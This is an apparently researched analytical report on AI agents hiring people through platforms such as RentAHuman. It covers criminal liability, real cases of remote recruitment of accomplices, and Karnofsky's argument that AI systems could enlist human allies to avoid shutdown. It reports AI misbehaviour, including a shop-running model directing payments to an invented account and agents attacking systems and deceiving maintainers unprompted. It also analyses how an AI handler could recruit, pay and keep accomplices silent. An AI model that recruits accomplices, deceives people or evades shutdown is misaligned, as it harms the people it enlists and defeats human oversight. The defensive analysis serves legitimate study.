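Most of the demand still seems to come from people. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas* reports an October analysis by MIT researcher Iman YeckehZaare, in which 87% of 779 listings were labelled as posted by humans and 9% as posted by AI agents or bots. YeckehZaare warned that nobody outside the company can check these labels, and in February they did not identify any programmatic posters, so 9% may be too low. But Liteplo said that the posters are usually people who run or use agents. Four workers told the Spanish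 newspaper *El País* that no AI had ever hired them. One had accepted tasks but never received the money, and his account held three dollars. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), *El País*' own report in English, calls the site's success "symbolic for now".

In-person errands made up 48.5% of the listings that YeckehZaare analysed. That is far more than the 14 on-site tasks counted in February, although the two counts probably used different definitions. Two completed jobs show how little some workers ask about the purpose of a job. In Budapest, somebody was paid $70 to hold a sign for two hours. The sign said that an AI had hired the holder, but a human artist had posted the job. In Porto, somebody was paid €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and film it, although the listing gave no reason.

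These people did harmless things in public places. None of the listings that Mehta and Deshkumar describe asks anyone to enter a guarded building, which is the hardest part of an attack like the one on Natanz. The closest work, mentioned by Financial Express, is setting up hardware in offices and equipment rooms. The site can supply a person near the building but not a contractor whom the guards already know, so a worker hired for that job would still need the office to let them in.

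### Trials of AI as a manager

Hiring somebody for one errand is easier than directing several people over weeks. *RentAHuman*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The profile reports no results, so it is unclear which decisions the AI made and when a person had to step in.

Better-documented trials took place in 2025. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Andon Labs employees did the physical work, such as restocking, when the model sent a request. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold goods below cost. At one point the model told customers to pay into an account it had made up. In the AI Village, a public experiment by the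 non-profit group Sage, several agents organised a story reading in a San Francisco park. The agents wrote the story and advertised the event, and a human volunteer hosted it. About 20 people came.

In both trials the people knew they were helping an AI and wanted to see what would happen. An accomplice in a crime has reasons to hesitate, ask for more money or disappear, and neither trial tested how an agent would cope with that. The payment errors are more relevant to an attack, because an agent that sends money to the wrong account, or promises what it can't deliver, gives a worker a reason to complain to the platform. Both trials used models much weaker than those of late 2026, so such errors may have become rarer.

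### Who answers for the crime

If an agent hires people for a crime, a court has to decide which of the humans involved is guilty. Krook compares the agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who may be the only one who knows the whole plan. English law usually requires both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention. The hired worker may have performed the act without the guilty state of mind, and the law does not recognise software as having a state of mind.

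When a person has planned a crime, the innocent agent principle holds that person liable even if whoever carries it out doesn't know it is a crime. Krook illustrates this with the old case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple. Unaware of the poison, she passed it to their child, who died. The court found the husband guilty of murder, although he had not handed the child the apple himself, and did not convict the wife. Similarly, someone who tells an AI agent to arrange a burglary can't escape liability by pointing out that the agent hired the driver, or that the driver thought the job was legal.

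A driver who knew the essential facts would be guilty too, even if nobody can convict the person who gave the order. Ignorance is a weaker defence for a worker who suspected the truth and chose not to ask, because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. An unexplained task such as the one in Porto is not suspicious enough for a court to do so, but a request to receive and forward a large transfer might be.

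Krook introduces three scenarios in which responsibility is harder to place:

- *The agent goes beyond a lawful instruction.* A user asks an agent to make a lot of money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to register the company and run meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime.
- *Nobody knows who the user is.* Prosecutors can't establish what the user wanted or whether the agent departed from it. The workers may be the only people whom the police can identify, which creates pressure to blame them.
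- *Many agents are involved.* A user starts a group of agents, which instruct further agents, which hire people. Each extra layer makes the outcome harder for the user to foresee, and several companies may have built the models.

He later adds a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards, and a group of users who each know only part of the plan. The first case is easy because that user had the intention.

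Krook measures the liability gap by assessing four parties (user, agent, developer and worker) in each of the five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in only one, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and the party is not liable in nine. This count exaggerates the problem because five of the nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which can't be liable under current law in any scenario. A victim also doesn't need every party to be liable, so the gap exists only where none of the humans is liable, as might happen in the pyramid scheme if the hired workers knew nothing.

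Two parts of his account of English law are also out of date, with opposite effects on the gap. He would hold a user responsible for a worse crime than the user requested if the user had foreseen that the agent might commit it. He relies on *Chan Wing-siu*, a 1980s decision whose rule the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* in 2016. Foresight is now only evidence of intention, so such a user might escape liability more easily than he supposes. He also writes that workers would be immune if the user abandoned the planned crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, however, a worker commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it, even if the crime never takes place.

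### Strict liability and its problems

Krook proposes to close the gap partly through *strict liability*, which holds people responsible for a result even if they neither intended it nor were careless. It would apply to users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, and to developers whose agents cause large-scale public harm. He also suggests making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, though he recognises that this could catch researchers who test those safeguards for good reasons.

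For users, the model is the Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the damage it does. A user who releases an agent known to be dangerous, such as one with no safeguards, would be responsible for what it did next. Krook concedes that this would not help if the agent had never misbehaved before, because the user would have had no warning. Another difficulty is that the Act deals with compensation, and making a user compensate a victim for unintended harm is much easier to justify than convicting the user of a crime for it.

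It is also getting harder for developers and informed companies to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and a Claude model had tried to deceive real software maintainers, in both cases without being told to. A court could therefore hold a developer or informed company liable for recklessness or negligence, at least for harms of a familiar kind, and would have less need of strict liability. A private user who asked an assistant to find cheap furniture would still have a good defence.

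The case for strict liability is strongest for developers. Krook compares them with chemical manufacturers, who may be liable for pollution regardless of fault because the rule makes them more vigilant. Developers choose the safeguards, can test an agent before release and can better afford the cost of a failure than a user or a worker. But Krook also objects that researchers have worked on such safeguards for many years and people still find ways round them. A developer could do everything currently possible and still commit an offence. The rule would also be hard to apply to the maker of a freely available model that somebody else has modified.

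Alternatively, the agent itself could be held responsible, as companies are. Krook rejects this because there would be nothing to punish. After a ban, a user could open a new session and have an identical agent repeat the offence. He is also sceptical of requiring a person to approve each decision, because agents make too many decisions and it is hard to know in advance which ones matter. For example, sending an email is routine unless the email contains a company's secrets.

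The proposal is least suited to hired workers. Krook includes them in his summary of strict liability, but he argues only that they should have a milder duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents. Strict liability would punish a person who took $10 to photograph a shopfront and had no way to know that burglars wanted the picture. It would also do little to deter the planner, who can replace one worker with another from a list of several hundred thousand.

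Even the milder duty assumes that workers know when they are dealing with an agent, and in February they could not tell this from RentAHuman's labels. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that platforms show how each listing was posted and warn workers about risky kinds of task. Honest workers could act on this information, but it would not expose an agent that posted through an ordinary browser or a human criminal who wrote the listing personally.

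## Recruiting and directing accomplices from a distance

Criminals and intelligence services already direct people they never meet. Their handlers advertise or send a message, describe the job, ask for proof and promise money, all online, so an AI could do the same work without a body. Cases of sabotage for hire, hosting computers for foreign workers, moving those workers' wages and bribing staff show what skills it would need. These cases are a biased sample because the public mostly learns about recruits who were caught or spoke up.

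### The Leyton warehouse fire

Late on 20 March 2024, two men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine, causing about £1.3 million in damage. According to the judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025), the Wagner Group commissioned the attack. Wagner, a private military company that the Russian leadership had taken under its direct control, did not need any Russian to enter Britain.

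The order passed through several people. A Telegram channel with over 500,000 subscribers had carried at least eight advertisements asking people in Europe to write to an account called Privet Bot. The judge described human recruiters behind the account, despite its name. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester, contacted it and had his first target within days, according to a CNN report on the trial carried by KRDO. Earl offered the job to Jake Reeves, an online contact in south London. Reeves passed it to Nii Kojo Mensah, whom he knew from college. Mensah brought in Jakeem Rose and Ugnius Asmena, and Asmena found a driver he knew through his mother. Wagner's recruiters had to persuade only Earl, because he and his contacts found the rest.

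Of these people, only Earl knew beforehand why the warehouse mattered. Reeves, Mensah, Rose and Asmena knew they were arranging or committing arson but not for whom, and the jury acquitted the driver of knowing involvement. The arsonists knew they were committing a crime, but they were unwitting accomplices because they did not know the attack's purpose. Another man, Ashton Evans, who bought drugs from Earl, had part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire and did not tell the authorities.

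Mensah told a probation officer that Reeves had offered him £20,000. He streamed the fire live to Earl, then began asking for his money. There is no evidence that he received it. Earl's contacts thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay the full fee. They also tightened their control, telling Earl that they had to approve the place and time of the next fire.

The recruits left plenty of evidence. Security cameras recorded Mensah and Rose at the warehouse, and Rose dropped a large knife there. Reeves, who by then knew about Wagner, boasted to a close friend about the work. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the fire, though the judge's account of the facts does not explain what first led them to him. The Independent reports that his phone contained videos of the fire, and that Privet Bot had told him to use a television drama about Soviet spies as a "manual". By the time of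 his arrest, he and Reeves were planning to attack two London businesses and kidnap their owner, a Russian dissident.

### A house full of laptops

North Korea earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false, stolen or borrowed identities. American employers usually mail new staff a laptop, so someone in the United States has to receive it. Christina Chapman received and kept laptops at her home in Arizona so that employers would believe the work was done in the country, and she sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad. According to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), the scheme reached 309 American companies and used 68 stolen identities.

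Gerut (2025) reports in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* that Chapman worked for the scheme for three years and at one point hired two assistants. Prosecutors put her fees at $176,850, which is about $59,000 a year and about 1% of the $17.1 million the scheme brought in.

She was also a money mule. Companies paid some of the workers' wages directly into her accounts, and she forged payroll cheques in the names of the stolen identities and sent the proceeds overseas. Her fees covered all her services, so the record does not show what the handlers paid for this part alone. The handlers lost money by relying on her accounts, because the court ordered her to forfeit a further $284,556 that she was due to pass on.

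Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. That may be true, but anyone forging cheques in strangers' names would realise that something was wrong. Like the men in Leyton, she could have known that the work was criminal without knowing who benefited.

Investigators searched her house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. She had labelled each one with the company and identity it was used for, which kept the work organised but also linked every laptop to a victim. When she learned of the raid, she deleted about ten Skype conversations. The official account omits how investigators found her, but the scheme was causing problems that neither she nor her handlers could control. Some of the people whose names the workers used acquired false tax debts, and one could not claim unemployment benefit because somebody was apparently working under the same social security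 number.

The workers still needed Chapman even though they used AI. Gerut reports that they sometimes used it to manage a dozen or more personas each. If AI lets one worker hold more jobs, somebody has to look after more laptops, so automating the remote work can increase demand for this kind of accomplice.

### Bribes for people with access

The thieves who stole customer data from Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, bribed support staff. Bloomberg's *Coinbase Hack Highlights How Greed Can Overwhelm Cyber Defenses* (2025) reports that they offered cash for names, addresses and images of identity documents so they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers out of their cryptocurrency. They also demanded a $20 million ransom from the company. Coinbase's security chief told Fortune (2025) that all the compromised support agents worked in India.

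Most of the detail comes from unproven allegations in a lawsuit against TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employed some of the people involved. *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) reports that the complaint accuses one employee of photographing customers' accounts for $200 a picture, starting in September 2024. She and another person allegedly recruited colleagues, including team leaders. TaskUs dismissed 226 people at her site, but says that it found only two who stole data and that the allegations have no merit.

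The alleged rate of $200 per picture is hard to take literally. According to the complaint, the employee took as many as 200 pictures on some days, which would have earned her $40,000 a day. The newsletter writer Molly White cites reports that such staff earned less than $5,000 a year. Perhaps the thieves did not pay for every picture, or the busiest days were rare. Even so, 25 pictures at that rate would have earned her more than a year's salary, and few employers could pay staff enough to compete with bribes that large.

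The recruits must have known that they were selling customers' data, though not necessarily how the buyers would use it. The thefts also left signs well before Coinbase announced the breach in May 2025. iTiger's *Coinbase breach linked to customer data leak in India, sources say*, a copy of a Reuters report, cites a filing in which Coinbase admitted that contractors had opened data "without business need" in previous months. Coinbase apparently caught individual thefts before it recognised that they were part of a single campaign. In December its chief executive announced that police in India had arrested a former support agent, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

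A failed recruitment attempt shows more clearly how a handler works. In July 2025 someone calling himself Syndicate, or "Syn", wrote to Joe Tidy, a BBC reporter on cyber crime. Tidy writes in *'You'll never need to work again'* that Syn offered him 15% of any ransom for access to his work computer, then raised the offer to 25%. Syn told him openly that his gang would break in and extort the BBC. To win Tidy's trust, he also offered a deposit of half a bitcoin, worth about $55,000.

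Syn wrongly assumed that Tidy had high-level access to the BBC's systems, and may not have realised that he was writing to a journalist. Tidy played along for three days, with a senior editor's knowledge. When he stalled, the gang lost patience and flooded his phone with login requests, hoping that he would approve one. He called the BBC's security team, which cut off all his access as a precaution. The gang apologised and repeated the offer, then deleted its account when he stopped answering.

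Syn claimed that employees at two other organisations had accepted such deals. Tidy could not confirm this, and a criminal trying to recruit someone has good reason to exaggerate.

### The handler's five jobs

The handlers in these cases had to find people, motivate them, tell them what to do, check that they had done it and pay them. AI systems have shown parts of each of these skills, mostly in settings that involved no crime.

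| Job | What human handlers did | What AI systems have been shown to do |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Advertised to large audiences, sent unsolicited messages, and let recruits bring in friends and colleagues | Research individuals, write to them and post jobs |
| Motivating | Offered money, flattered and applied pressure | Change opinions, raise donations and get people to install a harmless app |
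| Instructing | Sent pictures of the site and short orders | Assign work to shop staff and to other agents |
| Checking | Watched a live video and judged the damage | Use a platform that lets them review photographs from workers |
| Paying | Promised fees, offered a deposit, and sometimes withheld payment | Release payments from an account that a person has funded |

An AI system could probably have avoided Syn's mistake, since a brief search would have revealed Tidy's job. But profiles like those AI compiled in the phishing trials seldom show who has debts, resents an employer or would commit a crime for money. The most productive recruiters in Leyton, and allegedly at TaskUs, were people others already trusted. An AI handler could use such people too, because it would have to recruit only the first one itself. It would then have little control over who joined and how much they were told,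 as Wagner had little control over whom Reeves told.

The persuasion experiments are a weak guide to motivation because none of them asked anyone to break the law. Krook cites a closer, real case, that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered royal grounds with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. Chail had told a companion chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. The judge found that this was part of the reason he went ahead. Chail was mentally ill and had already formed the plan, so the chatbot strengthened an existing motive. Krook points out that an agent with money to offer could appeal to people who have no such motive.

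Paying may matter less than it seems, at least for a single job. The men in Leyton set the fire on a promise of payment, and Mensah was willing to consider another job afterwards, although there is no sign that he had been paid for the first. An AI system without any money could make the same promise. Somebody with a steady salary and more to lose may want a guarantee, which is presumably why Syn offered a deposit. RentAHuman holds the payment, which has a similar effect because, as Mehta and Deshkumar note, it reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other.

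Checking accomplices' work is the least tested of the five, because published trials of AI managers, such as Project Vend, used helpers with no reason to cheat. A live video is good evidence of a fire, but a courier can photograph the outside of a building and claim to have gone in. The same trick can fool human handlers.

### Getting money and passing identity checks

A handler with no human backer would also have to obtain money and accounts. The closest standard test is RepliBench, which AISI built to measure the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of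 the time. AISI still judged that models were unlikely to manage self-replication in real-world conditions, and it stresses that the improvement had appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

The 60% score combines very different tasks, so a model could reach it while failing every identity check. Handlers also need several tasks to succeed together. If opening an email account, passing an identity check and funding a wallet each succeeded independently 60% of the time, all three would succeed about 22% of the time. Retries would help only until the bank or platform noticed them.

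The later evidence is mixed, although the models of 2026 are much stronger. Identity checks often stopped GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulations. In the real incidents, Mythos 5 and OpenAI's agents were better at getting around checks or using someone else's access than at acquiring their own money and accounts. None of them was trying to hire anyone, so these cases may not show how well an agent would do if it tried to.

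An AI system that cannot pass identity checks could recruit a person to help it get past them. Chapman, who had a legal name, a bank account and an American address, helped North Korean workers verify identities that were not theirs. The AI system would first have to persuade such a person without being able to pay them, and would then depend on someone who could keep any money they received for it or go to the police.

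### The argument that AI could enlist human allies

Some writers on AI risk argue that AI systems could also recruit people to serve the systems' own goals. Holden Karnofsky makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that many AI systems are working together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed. He leaves the question of why they might try for other essays.

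In an older version of the argument, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system with "cognitive superpowers". In Karnofsky's summary, such a system could manipulate human psychology and quickly generate vast wealth for itself or its human allies. It would plan better than any human and would avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop. It would have less trouble with unreliable recruits than a human handler does, because it would foresee how they might fail.

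Karnofsky thinks the danger does not depend on superhuman ability. He considers an AI system that can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and pay for computers to run more copies.

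The AI systems' weak point is that people could switch off their servers. The systems would therefore need computers and premises safe from shutdown, and human allies are one way to get them. Karnofsky expects the systems to win allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment once the systems are in charge. They could give these people valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy property. The authorities would find the danger hard to detect because the property would officially belong to humans. The systems might also use threats to get help from a few people in key positions, such as political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

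He argues that software could be this dangerous even without a body. If a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, we would worry about them even though they could not touch anything here. He describes his scenarios as speculative, and his conclusion does not require any one of them to work. For example, AI systems might hide their activity on a company's own servers, and then they would need no allies to house them.

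Chapman's house is a small, real example of the arrangement he describes. For three years she kept machines at her own address for people abroad whom she may not have been able to identify, and they paid her ordinary fees for her help. Hosting a large population of AI systems would require a much larger operation. Ninety laptops fit in a suburban home, but the servers would need a great deal of electricity, cooling and equipment, which somebody would have to supply and bill for. Chapman's scheme also had the backing of a state with thousands of trained workers, whereas an AI system starting out alone would have neither the money nor the organisation.

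### Recruits who talk

The main objection to the argument is that human allies are unreliable. They boast, as Reeves did, or report the approach, as Tidy did. They lose things at the scene and keep records that prosecutors can use to convict everyone involved. Earl deleted messages and told Evans to do the same, but police still found the videos on his phone.

The risk that someone reports the plan grows with the number of recruits. If each of *n* recruits independently reports it with probability *p*, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. No one has measured *p*, so the values below are only illustrations.

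| Chance that each recruit reports | 3 recruits | 10 recruits | 30 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% | below 0.01% |

If each recruit has a 10% chance of reporting a plan, one with three recruits has a 73% chance of staying secret, and one with ten has a 35% chance. With seven or more, exposure is more likely than not. Secrecy also becomes less likely over time. If the 10% chance applies to each year, three recruits have only about a 21% chance of all staying silent for five years. Karnofsky's allies would have to keep their secret for as long as the AI systems needed protection, whereas the men in Leyton had to keep theirs for less than a day.

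People who turn the handler down may report the approach. If each person approached has a 10% chance of accepting, a 10% chance of reporting the approach and an 80% chance of ignoring it, the handler has only an even chance of finding one recruit before somebody reports. An AI system can send far more approaches than Syn could, but within one company that mostly makes the first report come sooner.

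Real recruits do not decide independently whether to report a plot, and this can help the handler. Friends may protect one another. If ten people would either all report or all stay silent, with the same 10% chance of reporting, the plan would stay secret 90% of the time instead of 35%. Handlers can also choose people who already have reasons to avoid the police. Evans was dealing drugs, and he hoped to make money from Earl's plans. Six men knew in advance that some crime was coming in Leyton, and no report stopped the fire. But six people who each had an independent 10% chance of reporting would all stay silent 53% of the time, so this case is weak evidence that such recruits are less likely than that to report.

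A report to the police also harms some handlers more than others. When police arrested Wagner's recruits in Britain, the recruiters stayed out of reach and could look for replacements. A handler who needs only one act of sabotage can accept that the recruits will probably go to prison. An AI system that runs on servers in an ally's building cannot treat that ally as expendable, because a report would lead police to the servers. The objection is therefore much stronger against lasting alliances than against hiring people for a single job.

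### Recruits with nothing to report

A planner can respond by dividing the work into small tasks that look innocent. Mehta and Deshkumar observe that workers on a hiring platform see a description of their task but not its aim. The driver in Leyton shows how this might work. On the jury's verdict, the driver took arsonists to a warehouse, stopping for petrol on the way, without knowingly taking part in the crime. People in that position have nothing to report, or don't recognise that they do, so their *p* could be close to zero.

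However, dividing the work also increases the number of people who could report the plan. If two recruits each have a 10% chance of reporting it, the plan stays secret 81% of the time. If the same work is split among ten people who each have a 2% chance, it stays secret 82% of the time. Splitting the work helps only if it reduces each person's chance of reporting by a larger factor than it increases the number of people.

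Some tasks also can't be made to look innocent. A driver may not know what the passengers intend, but whoever pours petrol on a building at night knows it is a crime. Employees who photograph customers' accounts for cash know they are betraying their employer. Carrying something into a site is easier to disguise, and people still dispute how much the man who reportedly took Stuxnet into Natanz understood. A planner can therefore reduce the number of people who know about the crime, but often not to zero.

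Uninformed recruits may also do worse work. Mensah and Rose did not know what the warehouse held or why anybody wanted it burned, so they could hardly judge which part mattered most. A recruit who does not know the goal can't adapt sensibly when a door is locked or a lorry driver starts fighting the fire, as one did in Leyton. The handler then has to notice the problem remotely and send new instructions in time. An AI system could reply within seconds at any hour, which is an advantage over a human handler, but it would have only the information the recruit's phone sent.

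The secrecy may also end after the attack, when people see their errand on the news and work out what they helped with. Somebody who believed the job was honest has little reason to delete the messages or lie to the police. Criminals may react differently. Reeves found out after the fire that he had been working for Wagner, and carried on. The Central Criminal Court treated the fire as connected to terrorism when sentencing all of the arsonists, but gave this connection less weight for those who had not known about it.

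### Where others can interrupt recruitment

Employers are well placed to stop bribed insiders because they can see what their staff do. Photographing a screen does not leave the record that a download would, but the employee still has to open the customer's account. A company can compare the accounts each person opens with the requests customers have made, and it can limit how many accounts each person opens in a day. An insider who opens 200 accounts a day could collect the details of 10,000 customers in 50 working days, but a limit of 20 a day would stretch that to 500. Coinbase evidently had some monitoring of this kind. It is harder to recognise that several small thefts at a contractor's office are connected.

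Remote hiring is harder to police from inside one company. An employer that posted a laptop to Chapman's house would normally know only about its own machine, while a delivery firm or an investigator comparing addresses could see dozens of laptops going to the same place. Meeting new employees in person or checking their identity more strictly would also expose many impostors. The workers in Chapman's scheme tried to get jobs at two government agencies and mostly failed, possibly because of tighter vetting, though the IRS account gives no reason.

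Employers can also make it easier for employees to report a criminal's approach. The BBC removed Tidy's access but later restored it with extra protection, and he was only inconvenienced. An employee who expects to be fired for replying to a criminal may not report it. If a better response from employers raised each recruit's chance of reporting from 10% to 20%, the chance of a plan with three recruits staying secret would fall from 73% to 51%.

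Banks have a chance to intervene when the money moves. They can treat it as suspicious when wages earned under several names arrive in one customer's account and then leave for another country. Stopping such transfers can deprive the handler of both the money and the mule, as the forfeited $284,556 suggests. If the recruit accepts cryptocurrency, as Syn wanted Tidy to, banks can do less until somebody tries to exchange it for ordinary money.

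Messaging and hiring platforms can remove advertisements and close accounts, but a handler can open new ones. Earlier studies that Mehta and Deshkumar cite found that anonymous criminal markets reliably return after the authorities shut them down. Platforms also usually can't read the encrypted private chats that follow an advertisement. A handler who recruits publicly would find it harder to keep out the police, who can answer an advertisement like anyone else. Earl had no sure way to tell whether a contact who claimed to be a British soldier was one, and Tidy suspected at first that Syn might be trying to entrap him. An AI handler could talk to many false recruits, since each conversation would take it little effort. But every undercover officer who answered would learn which accounts it used, what it asked for and how it proposed to pay.
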